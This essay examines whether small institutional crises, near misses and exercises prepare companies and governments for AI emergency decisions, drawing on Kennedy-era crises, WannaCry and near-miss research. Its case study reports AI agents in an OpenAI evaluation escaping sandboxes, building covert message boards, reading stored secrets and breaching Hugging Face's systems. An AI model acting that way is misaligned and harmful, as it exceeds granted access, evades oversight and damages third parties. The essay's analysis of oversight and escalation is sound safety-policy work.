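# Using minor institutional crises as rehearsals for AI emergency decision-making

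## Small crises, near misses and the decisions an AI emergency would demand

An AI emergency decision is an urgent choice about a dangerous AI system or incident, such as whether to halt a training run (the long computation that produces a model), withdraw a model that people already use, or alert a government. Companies and governments have had little practice at such choices, but far more experience with smaller crises such as outages, leadership disputes and product updates that go wrong. Researchers who study organizations have long disagreed about whether small crises prepare an institution for large ones. Some think small crises build the ability to respond, while others think people mostly learn from them to feel safe or to avoid whatever went wrong last time. Some researchers think institutions learn better from planned exercises than from accidents of any size.

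In a typical case, an on-call engineer at an AI company might receive an automated alert at two in the morning that a model under internal testing appears to be contacting machines outside its permissions. The logs are about equally consistent with a misconfigured test and a model working around its restrictions. Stopping the test would waste days of expensive computation and delay a project that senior people care about. The engineer is technically able to stop it, but does not know whether on-call staff may do so without approval, or whom to wake.

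OpenAI faced something close to this in June 2026, while running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can break into software, in sandboxes (isolated computers). On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report on the events that followed, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that the AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) were using an internal software service as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Two weeks later, agents in OpenAI's evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The June advice looks bad in hindsight, but the evaluation was a test of hacking, which is presumably part of why the activity did not alarm the staff more.

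### Who holds which decision

OpenAI's technical report lists several decisions besides stopping a system that need to be clearly assigned, including whether to isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. In a larger emergency, someone would also have to decide whether to withdraw a public model and warn the population. The table shows who would probably make each decision, though this varies between companies, and the law may not yet assign some of the government roles to anyone.

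| Decision | At a company | In a government |
|---|---|---|
| Treat an ambiguous alert as serious | Engineer or researcher on call | Nobody, unless the company reports it |
| Pause or end a run | On-call responders, then research leadership | An agency with power to order a shutdown, if one has it |
| Isolate systems and lock away the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Security team | An agency that can compel the firms renting out computing power |
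| Withdraw a released model | Senior leadership, advised by safety staff | The regulator for that market |
| Notify other firms and the authorities | Security and legal leadership | The office that receives incident reports |
| Warn the public | Chief executive | Head of government or a senior minister |
| Restart | Leadership, after a safety review | The regulator, where it has a say |

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees both. Bodies like these suit decisions that take days, but at two in the morning the decision belongs in practice to whoever is on call. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they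 can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which would, at least on paper, tell an unsure engineer what to do.

Stopping AI work can be expensive and delay research, but OpenAI sometimes does it. After the July incident, it paused some aspects of its AI training for two weeks and described significant expense and delay to its research (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) mentions a separate case, in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

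Governments have settled less. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers could stop it. In a pilot study, they rated 13 government capabilities against a range of scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios depended on 12 of the 13, so a single gap could make the response fail. They treat these numbers as tentative because they covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. The pattern is still plausible, because a shutdown order is of little use to an agency that cannot find the computers.

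*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) called for a clearer division of responsibility among US federal agencies, a hotline staffed by AI security experts, and regular drills. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold, according to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. In exercises by RAND, the US research organization, participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, made up of the president's most senior security officials, and recommend a response. The largest American decisions would plausibly fall to that committee. China has gone further, at least on paper. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency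 Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Even a duty to report can miss a serious incident if the model involved hasn't been released. The EU's duty begins when a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, but the model behind most of the July hacking was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

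### Incidents, near misses, emergencies and crises

People use these words almost interchangeably, but they refer to different features of an event. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses. An AI disaster, the most severe category, disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

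A near miss, in the narrower sense that matters for learning, is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, at least partly by luck. Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox and fails only because a server happens to be down for maintenance. That is a near miss, because the same attempt might succeed next week. It would not be one if the sandbox had stopped the model as designed. The two cases look alike from outside, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses.

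In an emergency, harm is under way or approaching, and delay makes it worse. A crisis is defined by who has to act. One trade article, Disaster Recovery Journal's *When an Incident Becomes a Crisis*, treats a technical incident as a crisis once it forces executives to make trade-offs, triggers disclosure duties or threatens the trust of people who depend on the organization. A minor institutional crisis, then, is an event that forces an organization's leaders to decide under time pressure and uncertainty, but causes only damage the organization can recover from.

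A server outage that engineers fix in two hours by following a written procedure is urgent, but it is not a crisis, because nobody in charge has had to decide anything. It would become one if, say, the engineers suspected an intruder and leaders had to choose between restoring service and preserving the evidence.

In a boardroom dispute, directors might dismiss the chief executive on a Friday, senior staff might threaten to resign, and by Sunday investors might want to know who runs the company. If the company survives, this is clearly a minor institutional crisis, but it is not an AI incident or a near miss in the technical sense, because no AI system has malfunctioned. It still tests whether people can quickly find out whose orders count, as an AI emergency would.

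The closest of these cases to an AI emergency is a harmful model update that the company withdraws. For example, an update makes a chatbot encourage users in dangerous plans. Reports arrive over a weekend, and leaders weigh the embarrassment of a reversal against the risk to users, then restore the previous version. This is an incident if users came to harm, or a near miss if a tester happened to notice the problem an hour before release. Either way, the company has practised withdrawing a model. The withdrawal is easy, though, because the old version is ready and the faulty one has stayed on the company's own machines. Neither would be true of a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

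### What an institution can take from a small crisis

The withdrawn update could have four different results. One is better crisis capacity, the ability to notice an emergency, reach the people with authority, decide and act in time, including in a case nobody has met before. For example, the company might discover that only two people can order a reversal and that both were on the same flight, and then give six people that power. That would help in any later emergency. Another result is preventing the same fault from recurring. The company might add a test for dangerous encouragement that stops future updates with that fault from reaching the public. This is worth having, but it would not help in an emergency with another cause.

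The company might also learn avoidance, which means staying away from whatever led to the bad experience without getting better at handling it. Managers may stop releasing updates of that type, or staff may become slower to raise an alarm after seeing that the person who raised this one lost a weekend and a promotion. The last possibility is reassurance, where leaders conclude that they caught the problem, that users forgave them, and that the system works. If they caught it largely by luck, this is near-miss bias, the tendency to read a near miss as a success and feel safer after it. All four can occur in one company after one event, so "we learned a lot from it" is weak evidence.

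OpenAI's handling of an outage in July 2026 shows how prevention can succeed without any gain in capacity. Late on July 4, the internal service that agents had been misusing stopped working under the volume of their activity. On July 5, responders found that this activity had compromised the service at administrator level. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weakness and brought up a rebuilt version. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The repair held against three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, but on July 8 agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

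The repair had not changed how information reached the people in charge. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the on-call responders had come across the board again on June 27. But OpenAI found that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. Had they known, they might have asked whether the evaluations should restart at all.

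The alert that led responders to stop the runs came at 12:03 Coordinated Universal Time on July 19, and they began stopping them at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of a machine beneath their sandbox. Responders spent some of that time on ordinary investigation, and OpenAI did stop the runs, which it had not done in June. But the evidence was much stronger by July, so the comparison cannot show that anyone had become better at deciding.

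### Reviews, exercises and two kinds of learning

An after-action review is a structured discussion of what people meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to change. Hospitals use a short form that may take three minutes or less. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), has a team recount the key events accurately, analyze why they occurred, and discuss what to repeat and what to change. It also calls for a method of formally changing the existing plan. Separate evidence addresses whether reviews change what people do afterwards.

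Exercises start from an invented emergency. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their decisions. The basic version in *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, presents a fixed situation and a list of problems. In a more advanced version, the facilitator introduces new pieces of information, known as injects, during the discussion, and the players' decisions affect what happens next. In an operational exercise, people carry out the actions using the real systems, phone lines and authorities. It may be a drill of a single function or a full-scale exercise with several organizations working in real time. Between these, FEMA describes functional exercises, in which managers respond in real time but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. The engineer from the opening case would say "I'd call the head of security" at a tabletop, but would dial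 the number in an operational exercise and might find that it belongs to someone who has left.

Reviews and exercises can both correct an error without changing the rule that produced it. The organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called this single-loop learning, and called changing the rule double-loop learning. In Argyris's thermostat example, switching on the heating whenever a room falls below 68 degrees is single-loop, while asking whether 68 is the right setting is double-loop. Blocking the known weakness on July 5 was single-loop learning. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards is closer to double-loop learning because it shifts the burden of proof. In June, the run continued for lack of a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, any severe alert, whatever its cause, stops the activity unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. A changed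 rule can still be a bad one. If most severe alerts turn out to be false, tired responders may become very quick to find reasons to dismiss them.

An outsider could in principle test whether a small crisis has built durable capacity by checking whether the institution decides faster or better in a different emergency a year later, with different staff. The emergency has to be different because the institution may only have learned to prevent the first one. A year is long enough for the fright to wear off, and new staff show whether the institution has kept the lesson or only the people who were there remember it. Speed alone would be a poor measure, since a company that shut everything down at each alert would be very fast. The decision also has to be sensible given what people knew when they made it. For OpenAI, a fair trial might come in the summer of 2027, if there were signs that someone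 was stealing a model's weights and the engineer on call had joined that spring. An observer would record how long the first warning took to reach a person with authority, and what that person then did.

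## The view that small crises prepare institutions for large ones

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast four months later (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), he said it was the most painful professional experience of his life, but he was glad that it had happened "relatively early". He thought it had given the company "some resilience" and called it "a preview for me" of what would happen as the stakes rose. He expected more high-stress moments, and said OpenAI would need a board and a team that could operate well under pressure.

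Some of the changes Altman described would count as gains in crisis capacity. The board had shrunk from nine members to six over about a year, and the directors could not agree on whom to add. After the crisis, OpenAI brought in people with more board experience. Altman himself said he had become less trusting by default and more inclined to plan for bad scenarios, which may have made him better prepared or merely warier. He also had an obvious reason to present the episode as useful, and he said he no longer spent much time thinking about it. Although the interview is good evidence of what he believed, it only weakly supports the claim that OpenAI would handle the next crisis better.

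### The argument step by step

Altman gave no argument for the view, but a defender could. The argument would need five premises, and different research tests each premise.

1. Small crises resemble large ones in the decisions they demand. In a boardroom dispute, as in an AI emergency, people need to know whose orders count. Studies of whether practice in one emergency helps in a larger or different one test this premise.
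2. Small crises reveal faults that plans hide. An emergency contact list looks fine until somebody has to use it. Research on near misses bears on this, because people can look straight at an exposed fault and see a success. So does research on planned exercises, which might expose the same faults more cheaply.
3. People remember small crises. Studies that follow organizations for years after an accident show how long the memory affects what they do.
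4. The institution stores the lesson in something that outlasts the people involved, such as a rule, a job or a piece of equipment. Research on after-action reviews bears on this, since a review is the usual means of turning an event into a changed rule.
5. Somebody uses the stored lesson in a later emergency. The most direct evidence would come from institutions that have had several crises, and a few AI companies now have.

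The argument needs all five premises. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, a lesson from a small crisis would carry over to a large one about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Defenders can reply that institutions have many small crises. At the same odds, three crises would give about a 70 percent chance that at least one lesson carried over. These numbers are only illustrative, and the reply assumes that each crisis is independent of the others, when a company that wrote nothing down after a crisis in the spring will probably write nothing down after one in the autumn.

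Small crises also have an advantage over written plans because they embarrass people. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis complained that executives change their procedures only to avoid repeating serious errors that have hurt their self-image. If that is even roughly true, a company may leave a known weakness alone for years, then fix it within a week of a bad headline. An outside adviser's warning would rarely have the same effect.

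### Drawing a lot from one event

A statistical objection to this view is that a single crisis is a sample of one, which is too small to support general conclusions. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on how organizations learn from rare events, distinguishes two ways of thinking about them. An organization can treat a rare event as a data point for estimating how often such events happen, in which case it learns very little, or as an opportunity to make sense of something unusual, in which case it can learn a good deal about how it works from a single failure.

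The theory behind the more hopeful answer comes from *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), which asks how organizations learn when history provides few examples and describes two strategies. One is to experience the event more richly. Besides how the crisis ended, an organization can record who knew what at each hour, which options people rejected, and what they would have liked to know. It can also ask people with different interests to interpret the same facts. A security engineer and a lawyer will probably disagree about why a decision took six hours, and both may be right.

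The other strategy is to simulate experience. An organization can treat events that almost happened as though they had, and can invent histories that differ from the real one in some important detail. OpenAI's leadership dispute shows how much this could add. By Altman's account, the low point came on Sunday evening, when the board appointed a new interim chief executive while he still expected to return. Suppose that an hour later the security team had reported a possible theft of model weights. Whose approval would the team have sought to shut down the servers, and would the two sides have given the same answer? Nothing like this seems to have happened that weekend, but working through these questions would make the governance dispute much more like a rehearsal for an AI emergency.

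The theory also raises some problems for the view it supports. Organizations concentrate on events that strike them as critical, and an event may seem critical because it changed the course of their history, upset their beliefs, or makes a powerful metaphor. None of these guarantees that organizations can learn much from it. The dismissal of a famous chief executive makes an excellent story. OpenAI's security alert of June 2026 can't have seemed much of a story at the time, but it probably contained more information about whether the company could recognize dangerous behavior by its agents.

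Organizations also need people to agree on what happened before they can act on it, and the account everyone can accept may be wrong. In the abstract of *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March and colleagues concede that the methods they observed do not guarantee valid knowledge or better performance. Their theory also lends some support to planned exercises, because an organization that can learn from events that almost happened can presumably learn from invented ones.

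### From the Bay of Pigs to the missile crisis

The best-known historical case for the view comes from John F. Kennedy's presidency. In April 1961, a force of Cuban exiles trained by US officers landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and failed completely. In October 1962, American intelligence found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy worked with a group of advisers known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, and got the missiles removed without a war. The Bay of Pigs was minor only in comparison with the missile crisis, and it was not minor for the exiles, but the administration could recover from the damage.

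Janis described how the meetings before the invasion discouraged objections. Kennedy let representatives of the CIA, which had planned the landing, answer each doubt as soon as someone raised it, and did not ask whether anyone else shared it. At the most important meeting he asked the advisers in turn for their votes, but did not call on Arthur Schlesinger, an aide he knew had serious misgivings. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, failed to pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. The CIA's planners assumed that Castro's air force was ineffectual, his army was weak, and he could not put down an uprising. According to Janis, all of these assumptions were wrong, and none of the advisers questioned them.

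The episode fits the premise that small crises reveal faults hidden by plans. Bromley Smith (1988), who was executive secretary of the National Security Council under Kennedy, quotes a January 1961 memorandum in which the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described how the government would identify crises. Bundy expected someone at the CIA or the Defense Department to ring an alarm whenever there was a strong conviction that the government needed to act promptly. He was writing about problems that needed action, not doubts about an American operation, but his plan assumed that people with strong convictions would voice them. Three months later, Schlesinger wrote down his objections in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions in the Cabinet Room. The crisis also exposed a simpler fault. Staff had relayed decisions about the movement of Navy ships and Air Force planes to the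 Pentagon over unclassified telephone lines.

Some changes followed within weeks. In May 1961, Navy construction crews turned a bowling alley in the White House basement into the Situation Room, where CIA duty officers received messages around the clock. Bundy moved from the building across the street to an office beside the Situation Room, and Kennedy appointed General Maxwell Taylor as his military representative. A study group that Kennedy had set up to examine the failure recommended, in effect, a headquarters for the Cold War, but he approved only a group to monitor counter-insurgency programs.

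Janis gave more weight to changes in how the advisers argued. He held that Kennedy had changed the group's process and that this kept ExComm from repeating the mistakes of 1961. He drew much of his list of nine recommendations from the missile crisis and another success, the planning of postwar aid to Europe. For example, a leader should ask every member to voice doubts and should not state a preference at the start. The group should sometimes split into subgroups that work separately, and should hold a "second-chance" meeting before it settles on a decision. Michael Roberto of Harvard Business School adds, in a comparison reproduced on the website Adam Smith, Esq., that Kennedy attended all the critical meetings on the Bay of Pigs but deliberately stayed away from the first ones on the missile crisis.

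Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library who has studied the recordings of ExComm's meetings, disputes parts of this story. His History News Network article *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* lists among the myths the claim that Kennedy stayed away so as not to inhibit his advisers. In another article for the same site, Stern describes Kennedy as the main source of caution. Kennedy repeatedly resisted pressure to bomb the missile sites or invade, and he refused to mine the international waters around Cuba or extend the blockade to Soviet aircraft. His brother Robert, whose memoir did much to create the picture of a group reasoning its way to a compromise, was by Stern's account confrontational throughout the crisis. If Stern is right, the outcome depended more on Kennedy's judgment than on a well-designed discussion. The Bay of Pigs may well have improved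 that judgment, but that would be learning by Kennedy rather than by the institution.

### Personal and institutional learning

A related objection applies even if Janis was right about the discussions. Membership of the two groups was, in his words, "essentially the same". He meant this to support his argument, because if the same people did much better the second time, a lack of talent cannot have caused the first failure. But it also means nobody can tell whether the institution learned anything. The advisers remembered the Bay of Pigs because they had been there. A company whose leaders all went through one crisis together may handle the next one well without leaving anything their successors could use.

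The advisers might have improved because they had worked together longer. Bundy blamed the failure partly on the participants' unfamiliarity with one another and with a new president. Schlesinger similarly argued that Kennedy, in office for only 77 days, did not know which advisers were competent and did not yet have people around him who felt able to raise hard questions. By October 1962 they had worked together for another eighteen months. If this explanation is right, they would probably have argued more freely in the missile crisis even without the invasion. It is hard to rule out because the same administration went through both crises, so we cannot see how it would have handled the second without the first.

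Events under the next president suggest that the habits of argument did not become part of the institution. Lyndon Johnson kept several of Kennedy's senior advisers, including Rusk, and Janis found the old symptoms in the small group that escalated the war in Vietnam. Members who expressed doubts had to keep them within acceptable bounds. When Bill Moyers, a regular dissenter, arrived at one meeting, Johnson greeted him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Some of the people who had been through both Cuban crises either did not carry the practice with them or could not keep it up under a leader who did not want it.

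The Situation Room did last, and President Obama followed the raid on Osama bin Laden from there in 2011. CIA's *Inside White House Situation* traces it to the need for rapid and secure presidential communications that the Bay of Pigs had revealed, and describes a later staff of about 30, with five teams keeping watch around the clock. The difference fits Levitt and March's (1988) argument that behavior in an organization rests on routines. New staff inherit a room with a duty roster as a routine, but the practice of inviting people to disagree with the president is much harder to hand over. Losing staff makes it harder still. *How can health systems sustain lessons drawn from emergency contexts*, a study of Colombia, found that burnout and turnover hindered further learning after crises.

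A lasting lesson can also be the wrong one. The historian Jim Rasenberger argues in the Los Angeles Times' *White House Situation Room* (2011) that Kennedy had needed better information about the invasion, but the Situation Room mainly gave him faster information. Rasenberger thinks the underlying weakness was how loosely Kennedy organized his staff. Bundy seems to have partly agreed, since in May 1961 he wrote to Kennedy about a "problem of management" and pleaded for a fixed time each day for a security briefing. Smith, who was closer to events, thought the lack of a formal system had little to do with the decision to invade. Two informed people can disagree about this decades later, which suggests how hard it is to draw the right lesson within a month.

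For AI companies, the case is more encouraging about equipment and standing duties than about judgment. A secure phone line, or a rule that on-call staff may stop a run, could plausibly survive a change of leadership, as the Situation Room did, but a chief executive's willingness to hear objections might not. Kennedy also had almost two weeks, whereas an engineer who suspects that a model is copying itself has no time for a second-chance meeting. Janis admitted that airing every objection could prolong the debate when a crisis needs an immediate answer.

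Unlike a planned rehearsal, a real small crisis can make the larger emergency more likely, even as it teaches the institution something. Stern argues that the Bay of Pigs, together with covert operations against Castro and plans for another invasion, helped cause the missile crisis.

### Crises and the institutions that already exist

A more cautious version of the view holds that crises improve institutions only under certain conditions. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) develop it in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They examine the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic to assess whether an AI crisis could break the international stalemate over AI rules. They conclude that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms, such as legal powers and international forums,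 but rarely create them from nothing.

The financial crisis led to extensive reform. Governments adopted the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold, and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the whole system. Regulators began scoring the largest banks, and any bank that scored above a set threshold automatically came under closer supervision. Most of these reforms built on existing bodies. Central banks and finance ministries already had the experts and the emergency powers, and even the Financial Stability Board succeeded an earlier forum. COVID-19 killed far more people but, in the judgment of Wilkinson and colleagues, produced few lasting international mechanisms, partly because the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers and was already weak.

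WannaCry is the closest of the three to a minor institutional crisis, although it was serious for the hospitals involved. In one day in May 2017, the program locked the files of more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and demanded payment to release them. It affected over a third of the trusts that run services for England's National Health Service (NHS), and cost the NHS £92 million. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. They were in much the same position as an on-call engineer who cannot reach anyone senior. Many organizations had made the ordinary mistake of not installing a repair for the weakness, which Microsoft had published two months before.

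Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, which had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response with private firms. Afterwards, the government centralized its handling of cyber crises and gave cyber risks a place in its central emergency unit. Wilkinson and colleagues take this as proof that "even limited crises can catalyse significant institutional change". Internationally, the same attack did little more than clarify some norms, because no institution had jurisdiction or a ready mechanism. This comparison is more useful than the one between banks and viruses, since the event was the same in both settings and the main difference was how prepared the institutions were to respond. But agreement among many countries is harder to reach than a decision by one government, whatever institutions they have.

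The evidence is also limited to three cases, which the authors chose for variety and do not present as a full survey. They measure success mainly by the rules and organizations that a crisis left behind. A new unit in London, for example, does not show that British hospitals would respond faster to another attack. Capable institutions might also have improved without a crisis, though more slowly.

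The condition is still plausible, and the White House case fits it fairly well. Kennedy got his Situation Room within weeks because much of it already existed. The secure lines and code machines were in a bomb shelter built in 1942, where staff used them only for tests, and the CIA could lend trained officers. A president without that equipment or an agency to staff the room might have learned the same lesson and been unable to act on it for a year.

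Applied to AI, the conditional version would predict very different results from the same small crisis. Suppose two companies each have a false alarm about a model trying to copy its weights. At one, on-call staff have the authority to stop the run, and a safety team examines every stoppage. The team finds that the alarm took 40 minutes to reach anybody and fixes the delay. The other company has no such staff, so the false alarm leads mostly to an argument about who should have responded. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to set up such arrangements before a crisis. They recommend giving public AI safety and security institutes a formal role in responding to crises, with triggers defined in advance, and drafting agreements that states can adopt quickly when the politics change. Their precedent is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone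 layer, in which governments agreed to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. A US-led draft of the amendment was ready years before they agreed to it.

On this version of the view, the governments least prepared for an AI emergency would also learn the least from a small one. Without a federal plan, a minor incident in the United States might lead to hearings and some good reporting, but it would be unclear which office should change its procedures.

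## The view that near misses teach reassurance or avoidance

Wilkinson and colleagues expect small crises to help institutions that have prepared for them. Other researchers are more pessimistic, because people often draw the wrong conclusion even in well-run institutions. A narrow escape tends to reassure them, so they keep doing what nearly hurt them, and a bad week may lead them to give up something worth doing.

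Both could happen at one AI company in the same week. Suppose on Monday a model escapes its sandbox but does no damage because the outside server it tries to reach is down for maintenance. The leaders are relieved and go on testing as before. On Thursday an engineer stops a different run because of an alert that turns out to be false. This wastes two days of computation and annoys the research director, so the engineer decides not to do it again. By Friday the company takes escapes less seriously and is slower to stop one, although everyone has reacted to experience fairly naturally.

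### How luck comes to look like success

In *Lessons learned in blood*, Tinsley, a professor of management at Georgetown University, argues that near misses come before many, perhaps most, man-made disasters. Organizations could use these near misses to prevent the disasters, but often they do not. Tinsley blames this partly on bad leadership and partly on ordinary psychology. Much of the evidence about the psychology comes from experiments Tinsley ran with Robin Dillon, also of Georgetown.

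In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and escaped failure by chance in a third. The lucky manager got about the same ratings as the successful one, and both got significantly higher ratings than the one whose mission failed. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so if participants had been rating the quality of the manager's decisions, they should have rated the lucky manager lower.

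The result fits a broader tendency, called outcome bias, to judge a decision by how it turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication of Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's 1988 experiment on this bias, again found that outcomes affected how people judged decisions. At an AI company, a research lead who skips a containment check without causing harm may well look like someone who delivers on time.

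Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether news of a near miss changes people's own choices. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive it. Materials published with the paper show that both groups saw the same failure data, but only one group saw a final paragraph about earlier near misses. Students' payoffs also depended on their choices. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 Harvard Business Review article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, gives figures for an experiment of this design. Participants learned that driving through an approaching severe sandstorm carried a 40 percent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. About three-quarters of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

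Both groups knew the 40 percent figure and could repeat it. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems, from calculated risk, which is the probability a person would work out from the data. News of a near miss lowered felt risk without necessarily lowering calculated risk. They speculate that felt risk comes from association, so memories of good outcomes make a situation seem safer, while calculated risk comes from following rules. If that is right, a better risk estimate may not make a leader much more cautious after a near miss. The leader could read that a model has a 5 percent chance of escaping, agree with the number, and approve the run anyway.

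Expertise doesn't seem to offer much protection against being reassured by near misses. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) studied members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, participants in both groups who had experienced a near miss with a flood chose less insurance than those who had not, and some chose none. People who had previously escaped by chance were also less willing to take precautions when deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane.

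Dillon and Tinsley (2015) looked at why in a later hurricane experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. They tested whether near misses change people's appetite for risk or their general optimism. Appetite for risk stayed about the same whatever people heard, but those who heard about a harmless near miss became more optimistic, which helped to explain why they took fewer precautions.

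Gambling research offers some independent support. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* reports two experiments, with 51 and 104 people, in which participants spun a wheel of fortune. Narrowly missing a large penalty made them feel luckier, and narrowly missing a jackpot made them feel less lucky, although they had won and lost nothing in either case.

Most of this research used invented situations and people deciding alone, and behavior in real emergencies may be less consistent. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after some residents had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the state later that year. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that looked for a "cry wolf" effect and found none. The unnecessary evacuations for Bertha had only a minor effect on people's decisions about Fran. Residents who had just evacuated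 for nothing had good reason to stay home the next time, so the laboratory effect may be weaker when people can also consult forecasts, official warnings and neighbors. Records from airlines and NASA offer a more direct test for organizations.

### What a harmless outcome is worth as evidence

Feeling safer after a harmless event is sometimes reasonable. If nobody knows how dangerous an activity is, each occasion that ends well is some evidence that the activity is fairly safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the right amount of reassurance, which is often very small.

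Suppose a company regularly tests models in a sandbox and has two hypotheses about the danger. Under the low-risk hypothesis each test has a 1 percent chance of ending in disaster, and under the high-risk hypothesis it has a 20 percent chance. The company begins by thinking the two equally likely. Then a test ends harmlessly, which had a 99 percent chance of happening under low risk and an 80 percent chance under high risk. The probability of the high-risk hypothesis becomes:

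(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.45

One harmless outcome lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis only from 50 percent to about 45 percent, because a good result would still be 80 percent likely if that hypothesis were true.

Now suppose that a safeguard failed during the same test, and that such failures are five times as likely under high risk as under low risk. The evidence for high risk then counts five times as much:

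(5 × 0.80) / (5 × 0.80 + 0.99) ≈ 0.80

The test ended just as harmlessly, but the company should now put the high-risk hypothesis at about 80 percent. The calculation simplifies by treating the failed safeguard and the harmless ending as separate pieces of evidence. The next table also gives the chance of disaster at the following test, averaged over the two hypotheses.

| What the company has seen | Probability of the high-risk hypothesis | Chance of disaster at the next test |
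|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 10.5% |
| One harmless test | 45% | 9.5% |
| One harmless test in which a safeguard failed | 80% | 16% |
| Ten harmless tests in a row | 11% | 3% |

The factor of five is invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. The failed safeguard outweighs the harmless ending if such failures are more than about 1.24 times as likely under high risk as under low risk (0.99 divided by 0.80), which most people would probably accept. At a factor of five, it would take about seven more harmless tests to return the company's estimate of the risk to its starting point.

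The last row of the table is more awkward for the pessimists, because a long run of good results is evidence of safety. Staff who have seen an alert go off hundreds of times without consequences have reason to stop worrying about it. But past results are a good guide only if the next occasion resembles the earlier ones. A nurse who occasionally breaks an infection-control rule will usually see nobody fall ill, and may conclude that the rules leave plenty of margin. That may be about right for most infections but badly wrong for Ebola. Similarly, ten harmless lapses in containing a weak model are little evidence that a lapse would be harmless with a model much better at escaping.

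Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants in the experiments were reasoning in this way, by Bayesian updating, but concluded that they were lowering their sense of the danger and not necessarily their estimate of its probability. In the rover experiment, a Bayesian would have had to argue that the stated 40 percent was too high, and the participants who drove on did not dispute that figure.

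### The hot stove effect

Avoidance comes instead from the hot stove effect, a lasting bias against an option that arises when one bad result ends all further trials of it. James March, one of the theorists who wrote about learning from samples of one, and Jerker Denrell named the effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

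In Denrell and March's model, a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives the same payoff, while the other's payoff varies but has the same average. After each choice, the learner compares the payoff with an aspiration level, which rises and falls with recent results. The learner becomes more likely to repeat the choice if the payoff was above that level and less likely if it was below. Over many rounds, learners drift toward the steady option, even though nothing in the model makes them dislike risk.

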